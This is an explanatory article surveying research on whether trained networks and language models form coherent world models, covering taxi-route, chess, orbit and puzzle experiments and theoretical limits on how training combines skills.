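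Scores on BFS questions have risen quickly. For texts above 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%. These scores cover a different range of lengths, so they can't be compared directly with the table. All these models predate GPT-6 Astra and the Claude and Gemini models of autumn 2026, so the difference between collecting and following links may be smaller now.

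It has become harder to tell from developers' own reports how well models reason over long texts. OpenAI's table of long-text results for Astra includes neither GraphWalks nor OOLONG, and Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists only a test called ProgramBench under long context. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven well-known families of long-text benchmarks in the main results tables for four recent Chinese models and found none, though all four tables included coding and agent tasks.

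Much of the remaining difficulty may come more from how disorganized a text is than from its length. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, has 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes, activity logs and similar material, averaging only 19,400 tokens. GPT-5.4, the best of the ten models tested, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and success was not strongly correlated with length. In one task, a book club plans a dinner over a long group chat, and the model has to work out the final date, place and guest list from messages that repeatedly change the plan. In such chats, the models often mixed up who was speaking or whom a message was about.

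## Can a model predict well without a coherent picture of its domain?

To follow a parcel through a log, a model has to keep track of who holds it. It needs a small world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and how actions change them. In chess the state is the position on the board, and in a city it might be a taxi's location. The usual test for a world model is whether the next move a network predicts is legal, but a network can pass that test almost perfectly and still have an incorrect model of the domain.

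### Playing Connect-4 without looking

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show how a model can predict well without a coherent picture of its domain. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row, so a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, regardless of which discs have been played, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

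The one-move test misses this because most boards allow the same next moves. Suppose column 1 holds ten discs on one board and none on another, and all seven columns are open on both. The legal moves differ only after 990 more discs go into column 1, which fills it on the first board but not on the second.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model's next-move predictions are exactly right after every possible history, the model has the whole structure of its domain right. This isn't guaranteed if the predictions are only 99% right.

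Their own two tests therefore look at longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above some threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner. What is legal from there doesn't depend on the route, so a coherent model should satisfy

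> continuations accepted after history 1 = continuations accepted after history 2

By the formal definition, a pair of histories scores 1 if this holds and 0 if it doesn't. Compression precision is the average score.

The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after one history but not the other. Distinction recall is the share of these real distinctions that the model also makes, and distinction precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. The Connect-4 model has a recall of 0 because it accepts every continuation after every history.

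### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They trained three transformers without a map. Each training example gave a ride's origin and destination, followed by its turns as compass directions. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

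All three did very well on the usual tests, where the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs, but the new tests gave a different result.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
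| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for the next turn are rounded, and no model was perfect.

The low distinction scores may partly reflect the routes used to train the first two models. A model trained only on efficient routes can reasonably assign a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1%, and the test then counts that turn as illegal according to the model. This explanation works less well for compression, at least with true shortest routes, because two taxis at the same corner with the same destination need the same directions from there.

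The result for shortest routes has held up. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new model on the same data and measured a compression precision of 0.108. They then trained models to predict up to eight turns ahead and to keep their predicted internal states close to the states they later reached. This raised compression precision only to 0.143.

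Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary next-token training puts no pressure on a transformer to condense the history into a summary of the current state, because it can look back at every earlier token whenever it needs to. Their method adds that pressure by also training the network to predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token.

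### An impossible map and a few detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 rides from the random-walk model. Their algorithm kept to the real streets as long as the rides allowed, but the map still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a check, they took correct rides and changed turns at random, at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one.

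They then tested whether the models could handle detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. A legal route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
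| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the second column, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn puts a detour in only about a third of rides, because the shortest routes in the training data average just under 40 turns. The share of valid routes fell by 30 points, so almost every ride with a detour produced an invalid route.

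The model trained on random walks handled detours far better. Even when every detour forced it to take the legal turn to which it had given the lowest probability, 93% of its routes were valid with detours at half of the turns, and 51% with detours at three-quarters. This model was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes (1.5 billion weights against 89 million) and saw about 40 times as many tokens. But the model trained with altered street lengths also had 1.5 billion weights and saw 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route model, and it did no better than that model. So the variety of the routes probably mattered more than size. A random walk keeps leaving the efficient route, which gives the model practice at continuing from wherever it ends up.

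### The map inside the random-walk model

The random-walk model may have a much better map than its routes suggest. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a direction in its activations for each intersection, meaning a pattern that grows stronger when the taxi is there. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from these patterns with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there.

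They also checked that the model uses this information. When they edited the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, the model's next turn took the taxi there in at least one test ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To test for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed in a turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of streets, and the correct neighbour was in the top five for 93.3%.

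The model also has a separate set of activations that encodes the direction of the destination. Removing these activations made it much worse at reaching distant destinations, though its turns stayed legal.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to superposition, in which the patterns that represent different intersections overlap. The patterns overlap because the model has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in only 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation lies in 244 of them. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can overwhelm it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the noise eliminated much of the probability of illegal turns. Many mix-ups are harmless because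 the patterns that overlap most tend to belong to intersections with the same legal turns.

The map-drawing test was likely to produce these errors because half of its rides began at least 32 moves from their destination, while training rides began about 9 moves away. Even so, only 8.5% of the test rides included an illegal turn. The check with random errors doesn't rule out this explanation, because the model's errors are concentrated in difficult parts of long rides instead of occurring at random.

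A low score on the compression test can also mean that the rest of the ride is hard, rather than that the model takes one intersection for two places. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories in which both ended at the same intersection. Although 94 pairs failed the test, the researchers could identify the correct intersection from the model's activations after both histories in every pair. When they moved the destination further away and left the histories unchanged, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

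This is strong evidence because it comes from changing the activations as well as reading them. But the detailed analysis covers only the best of the three models, and it doesn't explain away the failures of the shortest-route model on almost any detour. The random-walk model's problem seems to be more a failure to combine what it has learned than the lack of a map. It represents nearly all the streets and represents direction correctly, but it can lose track of its position when it has to use both on a long ride.

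### Legal chess moves that force illegal replies

An examiner can also search for a model's failures directly instead of hoping to find them by sampling. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) did this with chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. The definition doesn't require the model to consider every legal move possible, so it needs no probability threshold, and a single illegal move after such a sequence proves that the model is unsound.

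Researchers trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, on six collections of chess games using four training methods. Three collections contained games of random legal moves, and the other three contained games played by people or chess programs. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the larger collections chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

The adversary plays White and makes only legal moves. The strongest version picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games against each model from different openings in its training data. Against a model trained in the standard way on ten million random games, this version forced an illegal reply in 97.2% of games.

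Compounding error can't account for the adversary's success. If a model made illegal moves independently at a rate of 0.25%, the worst rate in the range above, it would make at least one in about 17% of games with 75 replies and 39% of games with 200. When White played the moves that the tested model itself preferred, the model replied illegally in 17.2% of games, which compounding error might explain.

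None of the 24 models was sound, but the training data made a large difference, and more games reliably helped. The models trained on 16 million human games with ordinary next-token prediction looked the most robust, and the strongest adversary succeeded against one of them in a little under 40% of games. Much of that robustness depended on familiar positions. When games began with 20 random legal moves, the adversary's success rate rose to 66.7%, and it reached 78.5% with 40 and 86.4% with 60. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that a model trained on good play steers the game back towards positions like those it has seen. Even 86.4% is below the 97.2% success rate against the model trained on random games, so random data didn't clearly produce the sounder model in chess, although it had in Manhattan. The comparison isn't exact, because the collections also differed in size.

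Many of the models also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules for moving the pieces are the same at move 151, so a model that worked only from the board should not have failed there.

### Correct boards and illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the position of every piece from each network's last layer. If the networks used this board state to choose their moves, an adversary that caused probe errors should also cause illegal moves. But an adversary that chose moves to maximise the probe's errors was less effective than random moves against all 12 models trained on random games.

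In models trained on the larger collections, between 81% and 98% of the illegal moves this adversary provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe read. The network usually contained enough information to rule the move out, but produced it anyway. Training networks to predict the board as well as the next move hardly improved their soundness.

Balogh and Jelasity also measured which changes to the last layer would most affect the board the probe reads and which would most affect the next move, and found that the two were almost unrelated. They conclude that in most of the models, the boards read by the probes play no causal role in choosing a move.

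The chess result seems to contradict the finding that the taxi model uses its map, as well as earlier studies that found a causal role for boards read from networks trained on Othello. But the methods differ. Beckmann and colleagues edited activations in the middle of the network, while the chess study looked at the last layer, where a network may have already finished using the board. The chess result is good evidence that the board in the last layer doesn't determine the move, but weaker evidence that no earlier layer uses one.

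### Accurate orbits and no law of gravity

In physics, a coherent picture might be a general law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems so well that its errors left less than 0.01% of the variation unexplained. Newton's law gives the force that produces these orbits:

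> F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines a network's answers rather than its activations, as an ordinary probe would. They trained the network further on small new tasks, a process known as fine-tuning, and examined how it filled in answers it hadn't been given. The right answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, so a network that represented orbits in those terms should give similar answers for similar states. Across 100 tasks with 100 examples each, this network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

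They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, then had a program search for a simple formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the star's mass. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses and distances, so the fault was in the network's predictions and not in the search.

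### Did the test damage the network?

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They left the network's weights unchanged and trained a simple linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force. A probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's computation accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05 with the true force.

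Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, since the star's mass was the same in all the fine-tuning examples and the network could stop representing quantities such as speed and distance. This explanation fits the part of the original study that used our solar system, but not the search for formulas, because the masses varied in that fine-tuning data. The formula they recovered from their own probe is also only approximate. It contains a 1/r² term, but adds a leftover expression where Newton's law has a product of the masses.

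Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks had learned to predict the explosion well, and linear probes could barely recover the energy from their representations, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network to predict the energy.

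The original study and this reply partly address different questions. A linear probe can show that the network contains information about the force. Fine-tuning shows whether the network will rely on that information when it learns a new task, which someone adapting a model for a new purpose needs to know.

### Kepler or Newton

The other reply changed how the network was trained. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first examined how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, which makes it hard to compute distances and therefore forces.

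Liu and colleagues gave the network plain numbers instead. Small errors then built up as it predicted further ahead, often until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to recover from errors.

What it learned then depended on how much of the past it could see:

| Positions the network could see | Force read by a probe (R²) | Shape of the ellipse read by a probe (R²) |
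|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

R² is the share of variation that the probe's reading explains. With a long history of positions, the network encoded the planet's elliptical path, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. It encoded the force when it had only two positions, which are enough under Newton's law because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

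Some of the near-perfect force reading requires almost nothing beyond three consecutive positions. Force is proportional to acceleration, and over short steps acceleration is roughly the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one. A linear probe can therefore read the components of the force from any network that holds those three positions. This doesn't explain how the probe could also read the force's magnitude. The simulations were also simpler than the original ones, with a single planet and the same gravitational strength in every system, so they could not show whether a network learns how force depends on mass.

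The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's picture here. Liu and colleagues got Newton's by withholding information, which they knew to do because they already knew the law. A network that fits ellipses has a coherent picture of orbits but might still fail a test for forces, so failing to find one particular world model doesn't prove that a network has none.

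### From small networks to large language models

Small networks trained from scratch are useful because researchers know the true rules of the domain and all of the training data. One clear counterexample is enough to show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a coherent world model, and the chess models provide many. Small networks can also show how a particular failure works, as the taxi model does.

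We can't tell from these results how often large language models fail in this way. The taxi models learned about Manhattan only from lists of turns, and the chess models shared one design and were less than a thousandth the size of many current language models. Large language models are also trained on maps, rulebooks and physics textbooks, and can often write out their reasoning or run a program to check a move.

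In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their two tests to eight language models, using statements about how three people were sitting in three seats. For instance, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" both put A in the middle and leave the same two arrangements possible, so a coherent model should allow the same further statements after either one.

| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
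|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110 billion weights) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Qwen had the highest compression score of the eight models, at 0.53, and none had a distinction recall above 0.57. Larger size and broader training had not yet solved the problem. But judging whether a statement is still possible when several arrangements remain may be a different skill from solving a puzzle with one answer. If so, some of these failures come from lacking the first skill.

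The 2025 orbit study also tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave them a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, and asked them to predict it at the rest. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers to be predicted were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so their failure was in not recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

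## Why does training produce reliable parts without a reliable whole?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Any set of weights with a low loss meets this objective, including one that relies on several narrow rules that happen to cover the examples.

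There are four main explanations for why training often ends there instead of at one general rule, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Where the whole should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases hardly affect the loss | On unusual inputs | More examples of those inputs |
| Some answers depend on many distant pieces at once | On common inputs too, and more often as the pieces multiply | Intermediate steps |
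| The training task can be done without combining anything | Even where the network has learned every piece | A different task using the same data |
| The network stores one rule as many separate fragments | When a familiar rule has to apply in a new setting | Pressure towards reusable internal structure |

### Rare cases are worth little

Suppose a network has to predict whether a large group of stones will survive, and large groups survive in 99.9% of the training positions. The network could ignore the details and give every large group a 99.9% chance. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened, so its average loss would be

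> −0.999 · ln(0.999) − 0.001 · ln(0.001) ≈ 0.0010 + 0.0069 = 0.0079

A network that always predicted 50% would have a loss of ln 2 (about 0.693), and a perfect one would have 0. The crude rule therefore achieves 98.9% of the possible improvement. Learning to count liberties properly around a ring could gain only the remaining 1.1%, while judging ordinary fights slightly better might gain more.

Partial fixes further reduce what the network gains by learning the general rule. If it learns to recognise the shapes that account for nine-tenths of the exceptions, its loss falls to about 0.0010, and learning the full rule would then add only 0.15% of the original improvement. KataGo's training on ring positions seems to have had this effect, since it learned to handle familiar rings but not new variants.

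The exceptions also give training little direction. In a batch of 1,000 positions, the one lost group pushes the predicted chance of survival down about as hard as the 999 surviving groups together push it up. These pushes cancel out unless the network already has an internal feature that distinguishes the lost group from the others. Training can then strengthen that feature.

A network can be wrong about much of its domain and still pass a random test. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes a network trained on a million points to tell apart two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 10 million test points. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes were too short or too long to stay between the spheres. The network would therefore misclassify some points on the spheres, but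 these were too rare for random sampling to find.

The failures on Nim and KataGo's losses after heavy training on rings showed that rarity can't be the whole explanation. A network that had learned the general rule wouldn't need examples of each kind of ring, so even if each kind was still rare in training, that wouldn't explain why the general rule is so hard to find.

### Answers that no small piece reveals

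Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a similar difficulty in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, adds up weighted evidence from many small detectors and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is connected if each detector covers only a limited patch.

An example with three long horizontal lines, one above another, shows why. At each end, a short link joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If one link goes up and the other goes down, all three lines are connected. If both links go to the same line, the third line is cut off.

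When the lines are long enough, no detector sees both ends. Let L↑ and L↓ be the total evidence from the left end when its link goes up or down, and R↑ and R↓ the same for the right end. The evidence from the middle never changes, so we can subtract it from the threshold and call the result t. To be right about all four figures, the perceptron needs

> L↑ + R↓ > t and L↓ + R↑ > t (connected)
>
> L↑ + R↑ ≤ t and L↓ + R↓ ≤ t (not connected)

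Adding the two conditions in the first line gives L↑ + L↓ + R↑ + R↓ > 2t. Adding the two in the second line gives L↑ + L↓ + R↑ + R↓ ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. Letting detectors look at scattered points doesn't solve the problem, because the number of points that some detector must examine grows with the size of the picture.

The proof assumes fixed detectors and a single addition, so it does not apply to KataGo or to transformers, whose many layers can pass information along a line. It does show that evidence from the parts can be useless when added up, because neither end of the figure indicates the answer by itself.

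*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure for transformers. A task's "globality degree" is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, allows noticeably better answers than guessing. The paper's main example uses 2*n* points whose links form either one large loop or two loops of *n* points each. The input lists the links, and the network must determine whether a path joins two marked points. Any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*.

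Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million weights on this task, using 512 new examples at every step. The amount of training needed grew roughly exponentially with *n*. The smallest model had not learned loops of seven or more points after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples. Each of the two answers was correct for half the examples, so the model didn't fail because one answer was rare.

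They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove part of this for a variant with either one loop of 3*n* points or three loops of *n*. The proof assumes random initial weights, so it doesn't cover a language model that has already learned useful skills. It also assumes an idealised form of gradient descent that averages over all possible examples, and that the network's size and amount of training grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*. Weights that solve the task do exist if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input size, so the proof concerns whether training can find them.

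The effect of written reasoning depends on what the model learns to write. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to a transformer that has space for intermediate steps but gets no guidance on how to use it. Transformers learned the task easily when the training examples showed the right steps, which follow the loop from one marked point until they reach the other or return to the start. Each of these steps requires finding only one link. But a model trained on six-step traces failed on twelve-step traces. It succeeded on the longer traces when each step could use only the question and the latest point, which forced the model to learn one step that it could repeat.

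In Go, unlike in the loop task, crude rules about large groups are nearly always right. Another experiment by Abbe and colleagues is closer to Go in this respect. They drew 24 random links among 24 points, and a transformer reached more than 80% accuracy within about 2,000 steps, apparently by relying on which points had many links. A network quickly learns a shortcut like this when one exists. The cases it still gets wrong may be as hard as the loop task, and there are fewer of them to learn from.

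### Looking up a fact before knowing which one

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a different limit, on what a network can compute however it was trained. Suppose a prompt lists many people's mothers, including Helen as John's mother, then lists many people's professions, and ends with the question "What is the profession of John's mother?" A single transformer layer has to collect information from both lists at once, so it can't use the first list to identify Helen before searching the second. It therefore needs a summary of the professions that would work whoever John's mother was.

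The layer summarizes its input through several attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average. With *H* heads, *d* numbers per head and *p* bits per number, the summary can hold *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits, where the extra number per head is the total weight needed for the average. A list that gives each of *n* people one of *n* professions contains *n* log₂ *n* bits, so if the summary holds fewer, the layer must get some questions wrong.

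For example, a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A random list of 2,000 people contains about 21,900 bits. By Peng and colleagues' formula, the layer would get at least 14% of random questions wrong.

They point out that the first list hardly matters to the proof. The same limit would apply to one list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the layer had to answer at a position that doesn't contain Einstein's name. The difficulty is looking up a fact before knowing which one is needed. This fits Greenblatt's finding that language models do much better when they can recall two facts at the same time than when the first fact determines which second one they need.

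The proof doesn't apply to models with a second layer, which can look for Helen after the first has found her. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the result to state-space models, an alternative to transformers, but only with one layer. Writing "Helen" before continuing also solves the problem. For long chains of lookups, however, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(*n*/(*Hdp*)).

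Peng and colleagues' result for transformers with many layers relies on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can run in memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, and following links through an arbitrary network probably needs more. The result holds only above some unknown input size, and Peng and colleagues call such results "mere warnings". The proof therefore can't be used to predict where current models will fail. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored perfectly on lookup chains of up to ten hops without written reasoning.

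### A training task that doesn't require combining

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether the training task itself causes the problem. They built artificial worlds with about 1,000 states and a few actions. Each action leads from any state to another, and a hidden rule governs the actions. For instance, if Left always undoes Right, and Left leads from state 2 to state 1, then Right must lead from state 1 to state 2.

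In the main experiments, the networks saw 95% of the single moves during training. A network that learned the rule could work out the other 5% from the moves it had seen.

Detkov and Thomson trained the networks on paths of two moves. In next-state training, the network receives the starting state, the first action, the middle state and the second action, and predicts the final state. Their alternative, compositional training, uses the same paths but hides the middle state, so the network has to combine the two actions internally.

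| Hidden rule | Accuracy on unseen moves, middle state shown | Middle state hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One action undoes another | Chance | 96% on average for these three rules |
| The order of two actions doesn't matter | Chance | |
| One action equals two others in sequence | Chance | |
| Repeating an action returns to the start | Chance | Chance |
| Two actions always do the same thing | Successful | 100% |

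The pattern was the same for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. Using a larger network, a larger world or longer training didn't help networks trained to predict the next state learn the rule that one action undoes another. Every network learned all the moves it had seen but got less than 1% of unseen moves right. At the largest size tested, hiding the middle state raised accuracy on unseen moves to 97%.

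When the middle state is shown, a network can learn each move as a separate fact, and its loss doesn't depend on whether those facts are consistent. When the middle state is hidden, the network needs an internal representation of it that works both as the result of the first action and as the starting point for the second. This probably makes the network connect what it learns about reaching a state with what it learns about leaving it. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the lack of such a connection kept language models from using an invented spouse's name to find the next fact.

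More examples helped only when the middle state was hidden during training. In worlds where one action equals two others in sequence, networks trained this way reached 2% accuracy on the unseen moves with 31 examples of the rule, 24% with 256 and 93% with 922. Networks trained with the middle state shown failed at every level. The number of examples therefore matters, but adding more can't make up for a training task that doesn't require the network to use them.

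### One more inference

Hiding the middle state did not produce networks that could follow a rule through all its consequences. Suppose Forward and Right lead to the same state in either order. Forward leads from state 1 to state 0, Right leads from 0 to 2, and Right also leads from 1 to 3. Forward must then lead from 3 to 2. Inferring this last move takes one round if the network has seen the other three, but two rounds if it first has to infer one of them.

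Networks trained on two-move paths got 95% of one-round moves right, but only 49% of two-round moves, 15% of three-round moves, and 5% of four-round moves. Compounding error can't explain the drop from 95% to 49%. Even if a two-round move required inferring all three supporting moves, and each inference succeeded independently 95% of the time, accuracy would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Training on paths of four moves instead of two raised accuracy on two-round moves to 95%, but accuracy on moves beyond two rounds still fell towards about 20%. The networks also learned the moves in order of depth, and only 3% of their correct inferences came before they had inferred the moves those inferences depended on. This suggests that they built later inferences on earlier ones.

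Hiding intermediate states also helped in more realistic settings. In a simulated house, networks learned to predict what an agent would see after moving. When training hid the view between two moves, accuracy rose from 51% to 93% on predictions that relied on the moves giving the same result in either order. Detkov and Thomson tested language models on family relationships. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never inferred that Vera was Dana's grandparent, while models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out the person in between, got 73% of such questions right.

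Part of the gain occurs because the second kind of sentence nearly states the answer. When Detkov and Thomson removed the equivalent paths from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50% with the middle state hidden and stayed at zero with it shown. Neither kind of sentence taught models to infer a child from a parent, probably because a parent can have several children.

However, hiding intermediate states isn't always enough. The taxi models were never given the intersections between turns either, but only the one trained on random walks could handle detours.

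### Rewarding the combination

Language models now go through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for separate skills teaches it to combine them. The tasks were operations on simple data structures. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A combined task might continue by deleting the first item and inserting 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

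In one experiment, one copy of Qwen3-4B was trained on single-skill tasks and another on combined tasks, for the same number of steps. Training on separate skills improved those skills but did little for the combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved both. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern when they had to mix insertions and deletions.

More practice doesn't explain the gap between the copies on the hardest test, in which the model had to work through separate branches and then merge the results. The copy trained on combinations may have had more practice, since each combined task contains several operations, but all versions of Qwen did nearly perfectly on the individual operations in that test. The accuracy of the copy trained only on separate operations still fell to nearly zero on larger combined problems. The copy trained on combinations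 did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply as the problems grew.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound:

> chance of failing the whole ≤ C × error rate on separate skills

C measures how poorly the separate tasks cover the situations that arise within the whole. For a ten-step task, C is 10 at best, and a 1% error rate on the separate tasks then guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% on the whole, which is ordinary compounding error. If one of these situations is five times rarer in single-skill training than under ideal coverage, C rises to at least 50, and the guaranteed limit on the failure rate rises to at least 50%. If a situation never occurs in single-skill training, such as a choice between several operations that are all ready to start, even perfect scores on the separate skills don't guarantee any limit on the failure rate of the whole.

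Reinforcement learning can therefore teach models to combine skills, at least when the rewarded tasks require it. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to apply one text-changing function to the result of another. A small test with software tools showed the same asymmetry as the data-structure tasks. Practice on single tool calls transferred poorly to requests that needed several calls, while practice on those requests improved performance on both kinds. The training did not give the models skills they lacked, since combined training improved performance only modestly on problems that also required new kinds of reasoning.

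### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can give the right outputs while representing its task badly. Under the paper's "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, conventional training tends to store one rule as several disconnected copies (fractured) and to mix up functions that should be independent (entangled). A unified, factored representation, by contrast, stores each rule once and keeps separate functions apart.

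Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from each generation. A small network produces each picture by calculating the colour of every point from its coordinates. One picture is a roughly symmetrical skull. The researchers took a network with the same arrangement of layers as the one that produces the skull, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

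Each unit's activity in such a network can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing some individual weights opens the skull's mouth or closes one eye. In the trained copy, the internal pictures are irregular and patchy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any single weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

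However, the trained copy colours every point correctly, so it doesn't fail at the whole task. Its internal disorder matters only if the network has to do or learn something new. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this with simple functions as well as Picbreeder images. They built a network by hand to compute *y* = |*x*|, so that changing one weight changes the slope on both sides of zero. They then repeatedly trained it to a new slope and back, using only positive values of *x*. The network stayed much more accurate on negative values than networks that had learned the function by gradient descent. But the advantage disappeared if the new slope was too different from the original.

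### How far does the fragmentation hypothesis reach?

One objection to the skull comparison is that a network may spread a tidy feature over many units, so looking at units one by one makes the network seem disordered. Kumar and colleagues tried other ways of dividing up the activity and changed the weights in random combinations. The trained copy still looked disordered, and the bred network still produced meaningful variations.

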